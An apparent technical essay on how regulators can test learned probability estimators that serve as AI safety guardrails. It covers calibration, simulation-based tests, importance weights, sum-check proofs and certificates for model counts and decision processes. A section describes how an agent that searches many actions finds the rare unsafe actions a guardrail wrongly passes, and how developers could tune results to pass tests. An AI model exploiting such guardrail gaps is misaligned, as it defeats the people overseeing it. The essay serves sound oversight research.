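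Bengio and colleagues' July 2026 paper includes a fallback result for what happens as computation grows without limit. If the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough, then the system's risk approaches that of the exact guardrail. This result requires fewer assumptions than their main theorem, but it doesn't establish how much computation a particular Predictor needs to be close enough.

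Even convergence wouldn't always be enough for the bound based on plausible theories. With α at 0.01, a network that reported 0.0099 for C, then 0.00999, then 0.009999, would converge to the true posterior, but the bound would stay at 0.02. A slightly lower α fixes this case, but the developer must choose α in advance without knowing which theories will fall near the cutoff.

The network's estimates are easier to check for theories already written down, because the ratio of two posteriors doesn't involve the evidence. C's score is 1/90 of A's, while the network's figures give a ratio of 1/181. A regulator who suspected a badly faulty meter could find this error by dividing one score by the other and comparing the result with the network's ratio, as long as both scores were practical to compute.

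## Tests an outside party can run on a learned estimator

The regulator can find the error about theory C by comparing scores only if it has a formula for the *likelihood*, the probability of the tap samples under each theory. Many outside parties lack such a formula. Some can only query the network, while others may also have the simulator that produced its training data, or the network's parameters. Each additional kind of access allows tests that can expose errors missed by tests that need less access.

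### Questions and answers only

The regulator can test calibration on real events using only the network's answers to its questions. It asks about events whose outcomes the network can't know, then checks, for example, whether those given a 10% probability happened about 10% of the time. To calculate the *expected calibration error*, the regulator sorts the forecasts into bins, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages those gaps. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

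*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) uses both the Brier score and calibration, because a forecaster that separates likely events from unlikely ones can have a good Brier score and still be overconfident. To avoid waiting for outcomes, it uses questions set at a past date, such as whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. The date has to be later than the model's training data, which might otherwise contain the answer.

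An estimator can be well calibrated and still be useless. If harm occurs at 2% of plants, a network that outputs 0.02 for every plant is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish dangerous plants from safe ones. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models' forecasts on prediction-market questions with a forecast that always gives the base rate.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), which had language models estimate success rates on cybersecurity tasks, makes a similar comparison by splitting the Brier score into parts. GPT-5.1 scored 0.129, while always giving the base rate would have scored 0.163 (lower is better). Telling cases apart improved GPT-5.1's score by 0.040, and poor calibration worsened it by 0.006.

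The same experiment shows how much data a calibration test needs. On a benchmark with 1,507 tasks behind each success rate, every model had a calibration error of 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, more than chance could explain. On two benchmarks with only 40 tasks behind each rate, chance alone could produce errors of about 4 points, so the test couldn't detect any miscalibration.

Coherence checks don't require outcome data. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.0087 that raising the dose causes harm and 0.95 that it doesn't. Someone could buy a bet on each at those prices, for 0.9587 in total, and collect 1 whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed profit. The regulator could also check that the probability of harm equals the average of its probabilities under each theory about the meter, weighted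 by the theories' posterior probabilities.

Inconsistent answers show that at least one is wrong, but passing a consistency check doesn't show that any are right. A network that always answered 0.001 for harm and 0.999 for no harm would pass the first check. The same paper describes a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that adjusts a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent, so a developer could improve the test result without learning anything about water.

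### How many trials a rare harm needs

If each trial has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of *n* independent trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 0.05:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The regulator needs about 345 trials without harm to support a claim that the probability of harm is below 0.0087, and about three million to support a claim that it is below one in a million. A single plant making one dosing decision a night would take more than 8,000 years to complete three million trials. A thousand plants could do it in about eight years if their results were independent and the plants were similar enough.

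The test is also hard for a safe system to pass. A system with a risk of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without harm. To have a 95% chance, a system would need a risk of about one in 58 million. If one harm occurs, the upper limit on the risk rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Forecasting benchmarks are far too small for such claims. *Future-as-Label* (2026) tests a language model on 500 generated questions and 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus. Even if a model had assigned all 793 events a probability near zero and none had happened, the upper limit on their average probability would be about 0.4%.

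The usual measures are also insensitive to rare events. If harm occurs in 0.87% of cases, a network that always outputs 0.0087 has an expected Brier score of 0.00862, and one that always outputs 0 has 0.00870. Calibration error computed with ten equal-width bins groups all forecasts below 10% together.

The trials have to come from the conditions in which the system will be used. Three million trials on summer nights give little assurance about a frozen intake in January. Simulated nights are much easier to run, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulator.

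### With a simulator

A simulator gives the regulator something the real plant doesn't, a known true answer for every case. *Simulation-based calibration*, which Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, uses these answers to test a whole posterior. Suppose the network estimates by what percentage the flow meter reads too high. The test has five steps:

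1. Draw a percentage from the prior.
2. Simulate tap samples from a plant whose meter has that error.
3. Give the network only the samples, and draw nine percentages from the posterior it reports.
4. Count how many of the nine are below the true percentage. This count, from 0 to 9, is the rank.
5. Repeat this 200 times and plot how often each rank occurs.

If the network's posterior is right, the true percentage and the nine draws come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks among them. Each rank should then occur about 20 times. If the network is overconfident, the true value falls above or below all nine draws too often, and the plot of ranks is U-shaped. An underconfident network produces a hump in the middle, and one that tends to guess too high or too low produces a slope.

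A network that ignores the tap samples and always returns the prior also passes. The true percentage and the network's nine draws all come from the prior, so every rank is still equally likely. Such a network would give theories A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each at every plant. It would report a 0.207 probability of harm whether the samples were normal or alarming.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that this blind spot, which many researchers thought unavoidable, comes from ranking only the unknown quantities. The paper's remedy is to rank a quantity that also depends on the data, usually the likelihood. In the paper's example, a posterior equal to the prior then failed after a handful of simulations, and a posterior that ignored one of three data points failed after about 20. When the posterior ignored one of 20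 points, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although ranking the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the problem fairly quickly.

A regulator with a simulator but no formula for the likelihood can instead plot the ranks separately for high and low tap samples. If a network returns the prior, its estimates will be too low in one group and too high in the other. But each group contains fewer simulations, and a regulator who tries many ways to divide them will sometimes get a false alarm.

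Ranking one quantity at a time can also miss errors in how unknowns are related. In the earlier example, either the meter or the chlorine stock was at fault, but not both. A network that gave each fault an independent 50% probability would be right about each fault separately, but would wrongly give "both" and "neither" a 25% probability each.

TARP ("tests of accuracy with random points") examines all the unknowns together. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*. For each simulation, the tester picks a random reference point and records what fraction of the network's draws are closer to it than the true answer is. Over many simulations, these fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Lemos, Coogan and colleagues prove that an estimator with the correct coverage for every way of choosing the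 reference points must be accurate. A real test tries only some of those ways, and a network that returns the prior also passes this test unless the reference points depend on the data.

A *classifier two-sample test* trains a second network, the classifier, to tell whether simulated tap samples are paired with the true answer or with a draw from the estimator. If the classifier is right clearly more than 50% of the time on new pairs, the estimator is wrong. Otherwise, the estimator may be accurate or the classifier may be weak.

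*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) reduces this ambiguity by using how the classifier ranks the pairs instead of its yes-or-no guesses. Even a poor classifier often ranks pairs slightly better than chance, and these slight differences add up over many pairs. One version of the test draws fresh simulations for every comparison, and another reuses one set to save computation. The paper compares the tests on an astronomy problem, reconstructing a distorted image of a galaxy with 256 unknown pixel values. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which each test raised an alarm. An accurate estimator should cause an alarm about 5% of the time.

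| Test | Exact estimator | 70% of full bias | Full bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| TARP | 4% | 6% | 24% |
| Ordinary classifier test | 2% | 76% | 100% |
| Rank-based, one shared set | 2% | 92% | 100% |
| Rank-based, fresh sets | 5% | 98% | 100% |

Lemos and colleagues found that TARP clearly exposed a biased estimator on a similar problem, but Bansal and colleagues say its results depend heavily on how the tester chooses the reference points. A regulator who received only a passing result from one of the first two tests would have learned very little about the galaxy estimator.

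Small errors about improbable theories are also hard for classifiers to detect. If the network gave C a posterior of 0.005 instead of 0.01, as before, even a perfect classifier would guess correctly only 50.25% of the time, and the ordinary test would need about 250,000 pairs to detect the error reliably. Counting only how often C appears would take several thousand pairs. A regulator who knows which theory would be dangerous should therefore test that theory directly.

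All these tests average over simulated plants, and an estimator that works on average can still fail on a particular dataset, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018) point out in *Yes, but Did It Work?*. *L-C2ST* (2023) adapts the classifier test to a single observation without draws from the true posterior, but its guarantee assumes an optimal classifier. An estimator can also pass all of these tests when the simulator models the plant incorrectly.

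### With the network's parameters

A regulator that has the parameters can run the network in private, so the developer can't tell which questions are tests. It can also look inside the network to check whether real data resemble the simulations used in training. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) do this check in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* by reducing each dataset to a short list of numbers, which can come from the network itself, and measuring how far the list is from the training average. They flag a dataset if this distance is larger than for 95% of the training data.

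A flag means that the plant's samples differ from the network's training data, but the network's answer may still be right. A small distance doesn't show that the answer is right, because the network could have ignored theory C throughout its training, including on samples like the plant's.

### With an explicit likelihood

If the regulator can calculate a theory's score, which is its prior times its likelihood, it can check the network's answer for the actual plant. It draws theories from the network's posterior and divides each one's score by the probability the network gave it to get an *importance weight*. For a perfect network, every weight equals the evidence, which is 0.1 in the plant example. The slightly wrong network gives weights of about 0.0994 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C. The regulator can detect the error from C's weight and correct it by counting each draw in proportion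 to its weight.

The correction becomes unreliable when a few huge weights dominate the rest. The *Pareto k̂ diagnostic* measures this risk by fitting a curve to the largest weights, 134 of them in a sample of 2,000. The fitted value, k̂, is higher when extreme weights are more common. Yao and colleagues consider the approximation good when k̂ is below 0.5, usable between 0.5 and 0.7, and unreliable above 0.7. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends a separate k̂ for the quantity of interest, which for the regulator would be the probability of harm.

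Li and colleagues combined these methods on four problems. They accepted the network's answer if the data passed the distance test. Otherwise they reweighted the draws and accepted the result if k̂ was at most 0.7. They used slower Markov chain Monte Carlo for the remaining datasets.

| Problem | Datasets | Passed distance test | Accepted after reweighting | Accepted after Markov chains | Unresolved |
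|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 |

The extreme-value datasets deliberately included cases unlike the training data. The two problems that used real data, on mice and human decisions, are more relevant to a regulator. The same network was suitable for most datasets but needed correction or replacement for others. Running Markov chains on every dataset would have taken about ten days of computing instead of half a day. For high-stakes uses, Li and colleagues suggest reweighting every answer, including those that pass the distance test. They also warn that training can become much harder with more than about ten unknowns.

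Reweighting can improve a good estimator too. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026), reweighting reduced the average error in the estimated means from 0.047 to 0.012 on 18 problems with known answers. The network's 90% intervals contained the true values 92% of the time before reweighting and 89% after.

A good k̂ shows that reweighting is likely to work, but the original answer may still be inaccurate. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019), an approximation with a k̂ of 0.40 was less accurate than another with 0.55. The regulator also can only weigh theories that the network proposes. If the network never proposes C but gets the ratio of A to B right, all the weights are equal and the diagnostic does not detect the omission.

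For GFlowNets, the regulator can avoid this by choosing the theory itself, provided someone thinks of C. It writes down C, finds a path by which the network could have built it, and calculates the trajectory balance loss on that path, which requires both the parameters and the score. If the network gives C a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 85, compared with zero for A and B. Hu and colleagues prove similar bounds for losses that check a single state or a single step, so the regulator could also use those losses to locate errors in the flow.

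An evidence lower bound such as −2.3041 doesn't show the network's error on its own, so Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, also obtain an upper bound on the log evidence. Their method, bidirectional Monte Carlo, moves gradually from the prior to the posterior and multiplies importance weights along the way, which tends to underestimate the log evidence. Running the same steps backwards from an exact posterior sample tends to overestimate it. The two estimates converge with more computation.

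If the upper estimate for the plant were −2.3016, the network's KL divergence from the posterior would probably be at most 0.0025 nats. That would rule out a network that had omitted C, since omitting C would add 0.01 nats. But the method needs an exact draw from the posterior. Such a draw is available only for simulated data, where it is the theory that generated the data. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) adds a protocol for checking how relevant the simulated results are to a real dataset.

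An easier check is to run several estimation methods and see whether they agree. But Grosse and colleagues warn that very different algorithms have given nearly the same value with high confidence when all of them were far from the truth.

*Stein discrepancies* avoid the evidence altogether. They use the slope of the log posterior, which is the same as the slope of the log score because the evidence is a constant. For one continuous unknown *x* with slope *s*(*x*), accurate draws satisfy

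average of [*s*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) + *f*′(*x*)] = 0

for every smooth function *f* that fades out far away. A *kernel Stein discrepancy* finds the largest violation over a broad set of such functions. It needs only the network's draws and the slope, so it works on real data.

The discrepancy can miss the error that matters for C. Suppose the meter reads either about right or about 50% too high, with almost nothing in between. The slope near 50% is the same whether the posterior probability of the too-high reading is 0.01 or 0.005, so the discrepancy hardly changes. *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023) found that once two such clusters were far enough apart, the test detected wrong proportions no more often than it gave false alarms. *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) proves a related result for a method that selects representative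 draws, and *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2025) proposes a weighted version of the discrepancy to reduce the problem.

### When an agent chooses the inputs

Suppose the estimator wrongly labels one action in 100,000 as safe. A regulator who tests 10,000 typical actions has a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. An agent that searches through a million possible actions will come across about ten of these mistakes. If those actions also bring more reward, as the dangerous arms did in the exploding bandit, the agent will tend to choose them, and most of the actions it carries out could then be dangerous.

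The guardrail allows some harmful actions by mistake, and an agent can find them just by searching for the most rewarding action allowed, even if it intends no harm. Hu and colleagues' bound for GFlowNets has the same weakness, because an agent's search can lead to places that the test hardly visited.

The regulator could run the trials with the agent connected, so that the 3/*n* limit applies to actions the agent chooses. This is much better evidence, but it stops applying once the developer updates the agent or the agent learns from its blocked proposals. The regulator could also search for mistakes itself, using the network's parameters to calculate which small changes to an input lower the estimated harm fastest, and then making those changes. Finding a single dangerous action that the estimator rates as safe refutes the developer's claim. An unsuccessful search shows only that this method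 found no such action with the computation used.

A neural network verifier's proof covers every input in a region, so its guarantee doesn't depend on who chooses the input. But such proofs are not yet feasible for the large estimators that need them most.

### Tests that others could repeat

A developer could publish most of these tests in a form that lets other people repeat them:

| Test | What to publish | What could go wrong |
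|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Dated questions, the network's answers and the outcomes | Later versions may have trained on the outcomes |
| Coherence | Sets of related questions | The developer may tune the network to those questions |
| Simulation-based calibration, TARP and classifier tests | Simulator, prior, test code and access to the network | The simulator may be secret, or wrong about the plant |
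| Distance test and balance losses | The network's parameters, and the training data or scores | The developer may refuse to release them |
| Importance weights | The draws, their reported probabilities and the formula for the score | The developer may leave out inconvenient draws |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | Simulated data, the theories behind them and the code | Repeating the runs may take a lot of computation |

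Software for some of these tests already exists. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) describes a Python library that produces standard plots and numerical summaries of a network's calibration and how well it recovers known values. Two regulators with the same network and simulator could therefore easily compare results.

The importance weights come closest to a certificate. Anyone with the formula can recalculate the scores in the file without running the network and spot any that are incorrect. The file doesn't prove that the draws came from the network or that nobody removed the ones with large weights. The regulator can prevent much of this tampering by choosing the random seed after the developer has fixed the network, then repeating some of the draws itself.

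## Certifying a probability inside a fully specified model

A developer can remove some of this uncertainty by writing down the theories about the plant, their prior, the data and a formula for the likelihood. The posterior probability of harm then has only one correct value, and the regulator could ask for a certificate that the developer's number is right.

Suppose tap samples are high exactly when the flow meter reads too high, the chlorine stock is stronger than its label, or both. The prior probability is 0.1 for a faulty meter and 0.2 for strong stock, and the two are independent.

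| Meter | Stock | Prior probability | High samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Strong | 0.02 | Yes |
| Faulty | Normal | 0.08 | Yes |
| Accurate | Strong | 0.18 | Yes |
| Accurate | Normal | 0.72 | No |

If the samples are high, the posterior probability of a faulty meter is the sum of the first two rows divided by the sum of the first three, 0.10/0.28, or about 0.36. Every posterior is a ratio of two sums like this. For the plant with 60 components, the table has 2⁶⁰ rows. A certificate then has to show that the developer included every row that fits the data and counted none twice, whereas an LRAT proof shows only that no row fits.

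### Why some posteriors probably have no short certificate

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no questions into classes. A question is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. The class *PP* contains questions about majorities, such as whether more than half of all combinations of true and false values for a formula's variables make the formula true.

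A *Bayesian network* is a model that gives the probability of each variable for every setting of its direct causes. Deciding whether a posterior in such a network is above a threshold is *PP-complete*, as *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) explains. This means the problem is in PP and every other problem in PP can be translated into it quickly. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (2016) proves that the problem is PP-complete even when every effect is the OR of its causes, like the high samples in the table.

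Suppose every true claim of the form "this posterior is above *q*" had a short certificate. Every question in PP would then be in NP. NP is contained in PP, a standard fact that *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) includes in its overview, so the two classes would be equal. PP is also symmetric between "yes" and "no" answers, because harm has a probability of at most *q* exactly when no harm has a probability of at least 1 − *q*. "No" answers would therefore have short certificates too, and NP would equal coNP.

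The *polynomial hierarchy* would then collapse. The hierarchy is an infinite series of classes of questions built by alternating "there is" and "for every", as in "is there a dose that is safe for every combination of faults?" If NP equalled coNP, all of these questions would be in NP. Most complexity theorists think NP and coNP are different, but nobody has proved it.

The argument is about the worst case. Many models have short certificates, and every model has a long one, which is the full table. Proving that a sum is large is easier than proving that it is small. The third row alone shows that the denominator in the example is at least 0.18, but an upper limit has to account for every unlisted row. To show that harm is improbable, a developer needs an upper limit on the numerator, which is harder to prove than a lower one. A bound based on the worst plausible theory can be easier to certify,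 because comparing two theories doesn't require the total.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT, where each clause has at most three parts, takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables, for some constant *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it with proofs in Lean. Their algorithms also count solutions (Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states this for its own), so they apply to sums like those in a posterior.

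*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to roughly *n* × (log log *n*)/√(log *n*), up to a constant factor in the exponent. The exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*, but the running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. The refutation therefore doesn't provide short certificates. It also doesn't weaken the argument against them, which assumes that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse and doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

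Nobody can now cite ETH as a reason why recomputing these sums must take exponential time. In principle, the regulator could recompute them somewhat faster than exponential time without a certificate, but in practice this makes no difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method in today's SAT solvers.

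Fortnow also explains why the result doesn't extend to all of NP. Translating another problem into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the gain disappears. Translating a posterior with detailed numerical weights can do the same.

It is still unknown whether P equals NP, that is, whether answers that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly. In December, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P and NP are probably different, but that neither people nor machines are likely to prove it in Fortnow's lifetime. A reader objected that AI might soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, which is fair given this year's results. A proof that P equals NP would collapse the polynomial hierarchy and remove the argument against short certificates, but a proof that they differ would leave the relationship between PP and NP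 open.

### Checking a sum with random questions

The argument against short certificates applies to a checker that reads a fixed file and never makes a mistake. A regulator who can ask the developer random questions and accepts a tiny chance of error can check enormous sums quickly with the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992.

The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial. Let x be 1 if the meter is faulty and y be 1 if the stock is strong, and let

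g(x, y) = x + y − xy

This equals 1 when at least one fault is present and 0 otherwise. Its sum over the four combinations is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of rows with high samples. The developer, whose role is called the *prover*, can convince the regulator of this as follows:

1. The developer claims that the sum is 3.
2. The developer leaves the first variable open, adds up g for y = 0 and y = 1, and sends the result, g₁(X) = X + 1.
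3. The regulator checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random number, say 5, and calculates g₁(5) = 6.
4. The developer now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6, and sends g₂(Y) = g(5, Y) = 5 − 4Y.
5. The regulator checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 5 + 1 = 6. It picks another random number, say 7, and compares g₂(7) with g(5, 7). Both are −23, so it accepts.

The number 5 is useful because a false claim almost always produces a wrong value there, even though 5 doesn't describe any state of the meter. Suppose the developer had claimed a sum of 4. X + 1 would fail the first check, so the developer would have to send something else, such as 2X + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. At X = 5 the false line gives 11 instead of 6, so the developer has to defend another false claim. This continues until the last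 step, where the regulator calculates g itself and finds the mismatch.

In practice, both parties calculate with remainders modulo a large prime, so the regulator can choose its random numbers from a finite set. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) shows that the regulator accepts a false claim with probability at most *N* × *d*/*q*, where *N* is the number of variables, *d* is the polynomial's degree in each variable and *q* is the size of the set. For 60 components, the protocol takes 60 rounds instead of 2⁶⁰ additions. The Archive of Formal Proofs, a library for Isabelle, contains a machine-checked proof of this guarantee, and *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on that proof.

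To check a posterior, the developer multiplies g by the prior. With the weights written as whole numbers, the polynomial is

(x + y − xy) × (x + 9(1 − x)) × (2y + 8(1 − y))

and its sum is 28. A second run with an extra factor of x gives 10, and the regulator divides 10 by 28. The developer now sends curves instead of straight lines, but two different curves of low degree also meet in only a few points.

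*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives language models this kind of task on a much larger scale. Each model must add up the weights of at least 2²⁸⁸ combinations and prove the total by sum-check. The weight of a combination is a product of entries from small tables, much as in a Bayesian network. The prime is 2⁶¹ − 1. In each round, the chance of missing a false answer is at most 5 divided by the prime, and there are at most 400 rounds, so the total chance of error is below one in a quadrillion.

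A sum over that many combinations could be larger than the prime, and the protocol checks only the remainder after dividing by the prime. For large counts, *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the prover state the exact number first and the checker then pick a prime at random. A false number would be very unlikely to leave the right remainder.

### The cost of answering the questions

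Sum-check makes the regulator's work easy, but the developer still has to know the answer. A simple prover has to add up every combination before it can send the first line, and this takes exponential time. Couillard and colleagues say this is why nobody used such protocols in practice.

Their program, blic, solves problems using *binary decision diagrams*, graphs that store a formula compactly by merging repeated parts. They proved that the graphs it builds while solving a problem already contain the polynomials that the protocol needs. On average, running the prover took about 2.8 times as long as computing the answer.

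blic was tested on formulas with "for every" and "there is", which have yes-or-no answers, although the protocol also works for counts. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, blic solved 96 of 172 problems, while three other solvers each solved between 87 and 98. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in 800 million, and repeating the check reduces it further. The table compares blic with PGBDDQ, a solver that writes an ordinary proof file, on a game of placing dominoes.

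| Size of game | Program | Solving | Data sent | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | blic | 0.54 s | 12 MB | 0.07 s |
| 20 | PGBDDQ | 83 s | 199 MB | 80 s |
| 40 | blic | 25 s | 132 MB | 0.95 s |
| 40 | PGBDDQ | 4,864 s | 7,465 MB | 5,141 s |

PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, which explains part of the difference. Binary decision diagrams become too large for many problems. Couillard and colleagues left open whether modern SAT solvers could act as provers with similar computational overhead.

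An interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the random numbers. If the regulator published its conversation with the developer, a customer would have to trust that the developer hadn't known the numbers in advance. A developer who knew the regulator would pick 5 could send a false line that passes through the right value at 5. Each outside party would therefore need its own session, whereas anyone can check a proof file at any time.

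### Certificates for exact counts

The developer can also produce a file by first rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to count. "The meter is faulty or the stock is strong" is equivalent to "the meter is faulty, or the meter is accurate and the stock is strong". The two alternatives can't both be true, so their probabilities add. The two conditions in the second alternative involve different variables, so their probabilities multiply. This gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, as before.

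In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) call a formula in this form a *partitioned-operation graph*. A program can compute the graph's weighted total in one pass from bottom to top. Building the graph is the hard part, since it can be exponentially larger than the original formula. An existing program, D4, builds the graph but gives no evidence that it has the same solutions as the original formula.

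Their certificate format, CPOG, describes the graph, shows that the alternatives at every sum exclude each other, and proves that the formula and the graph imply each other. The proof steps have hints like those in LRAT, but CPOG doesn't allow RAT steps because they can remove solutions. For example, "x₁ or x₃" has six solutions over three variables. RAT permits adding the clause "x₂ or not x₃", which leaves four. That is harmless when checking only whether a solution exists, but it would make a count wrong. An earlier certification method relied on drat-trim, which accepts RAT steps, and Bryant and colleagues confirmed that someone could trick the method into accepting a wrong graph.

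Bryant and colleagues tested CPOG on a laptop with 180 formulas from a 2022 counting competition, the largest of which had about 2.75 million clauses. D4 finished 123 of them within 4,000 seconds each, and they fully verified 111 of those. Writing the certificate, checking it and computing the count typically took 12.5 times as long as D4's run, and some certificates were over 150 GB. A checker with a correctness proof in Lean was typically about 3.5 times slower than an ordinary one in C.

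For seven more formulas, they could prove only that every solution of the graph is a solution of the formula, which gives a lower limit on the total. A developer trying to prove that harm is improbable could use such a limit for the denominator of the probability, but not for the numerator.

Fichte and Szeider's *count-catcher* (2026) turns CPOG certificates into Lean theorems. It succeeded on 96 of the same 180 formulas, with certificates of up to 33.9 GB. The typical Lean run took 15.7 seconds, about half as long as producing the certificate. Nearly all the failures came from D4 or from the program that writes the certificates.

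Fichte and Szeider's largest result is the number of Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. There are about 1.09 × 10²⁰ of them, far too many to list. They split the problem into 737 counts, whose certificates total 7.9 TB, and Lean checked the certificates in about 90 hours. The theorem depends on compiled code, as Szeider's SAT results do.

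Their comparison with Bryant and colleagues' checkers gives a good reason to use a verified checker. The C checker reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates because of a bug in how it handled fractions, which a one-line change fixes. The Lean checker was right every time, although its correctness proof relied on two unproved lemmas in a library. Fichte and Szeider have since proved what the checker needs without those lemmas.

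count-catcher can't yet handle weights, so it can't directly produce a theorem about a posterior. A developer could replace some weights with extra variables. For instance, a fault with a probability of 1/4 could occur exactly when two additional variables are both true. The plain count would then reflect the weight, but the formula would be larger and harder to count. CPOG's own tools already handle decimal weights exactly, so the regulator could use them for both sums today.

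### Approximate counts

A regulator may not need an exact count. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) proves in Isabelle that the algorithm ApproxMC returns a count within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm adds random constraints, such as "an odd number of these 30 components are faulty", each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions. It then counts the few that are left. If 40 solutions are left after 15 constraints, the estimate is 40 × 2¹⁵, or about 1.3 million. The researchers also provide a verified checker for the counts the algorithm makes along the way.

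A posterior is a ratio of two counts, so their errors combine. With ε at 0.1, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.21. If the estimate were 0.0087, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.0072 to 0.0105, so the estimate wouldn't show that the probability of harm is below 0.01. The regulator should also choose the random constraints, because otherwise a developer could try many sets and submit the one that gives the most favorable answer.

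A regulator can estimate an ordinary probability without a certificate by simulating the model 10,000 times, which will usually get within one percentage point. Estimating a posterior this way is much harder, because only simulations that match the data are useful. If the observed tap samples have a probability of one in a million, getting 10,000 useful simulations would take about ten billion attempts.

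### Bounds that cover every strategy

The plant's state changes from night to night, and an AI agent may choose what to do in each state. A *Markov decision process* describes this with a list of states, the actions available in each one, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The regulator might ask for the highest probability of ever reaching a harmful state under any choice of actions.

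Suppose the plant starts each season in the "normal" state. From normal, the season can end safely or the meter can drift. A drifting meter can lead to an overdose or back to normal. The developer supplies one number for each state as a certificate: 0.011 for normal, 0.11 for drifting, 1 for overdose and 0 for the end of the season. For each action, the regulator averages the numbers for the possible next states and checks that the result isn't above the number for the current state.

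| State and action | Probabilities of the next state | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, raise dose | 0.1 drifting, 0.9 season ends | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Normal, keep dose | 0.05 drifting, 0.95 season ends | 0.0055 | 0.011 |
| Drifting, continue | 0.1 overdose, 0.9 normal | 0.1099 | 0.11 |
| Drifting, inspect meter | 0.02 overdose, 0.98 normal | 0.0308 | 0.11 |

All four checks pass, so the numbers form a supermartingale under any strategy. By Ville's inequality, a process that starts at 0.011 has at most a 0.011 chance of ever reaching 1, the value for an overdose. The exact maximum is about 0.01099, and the certificate remains valid despite the rounding. Because the bound covers every sequence of actions, an agent that searches for a risky sequence can't exceed it within the model. The bound also limits the risk over the whole season, not the risk of a single decision.

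In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) developed certificates for the probability of reaching a state and for expected rewards in any finite Markov decision process. Standard algorithms can produce these certificates with little extra work. The researchers proved the method sound in Isabelle, built a verified checker, and extended Storm, a widely used tool for analyzing such processes, to write the certificates. They then certified the reference results in a standard set of benchmarks, which nobody had formally certified before.

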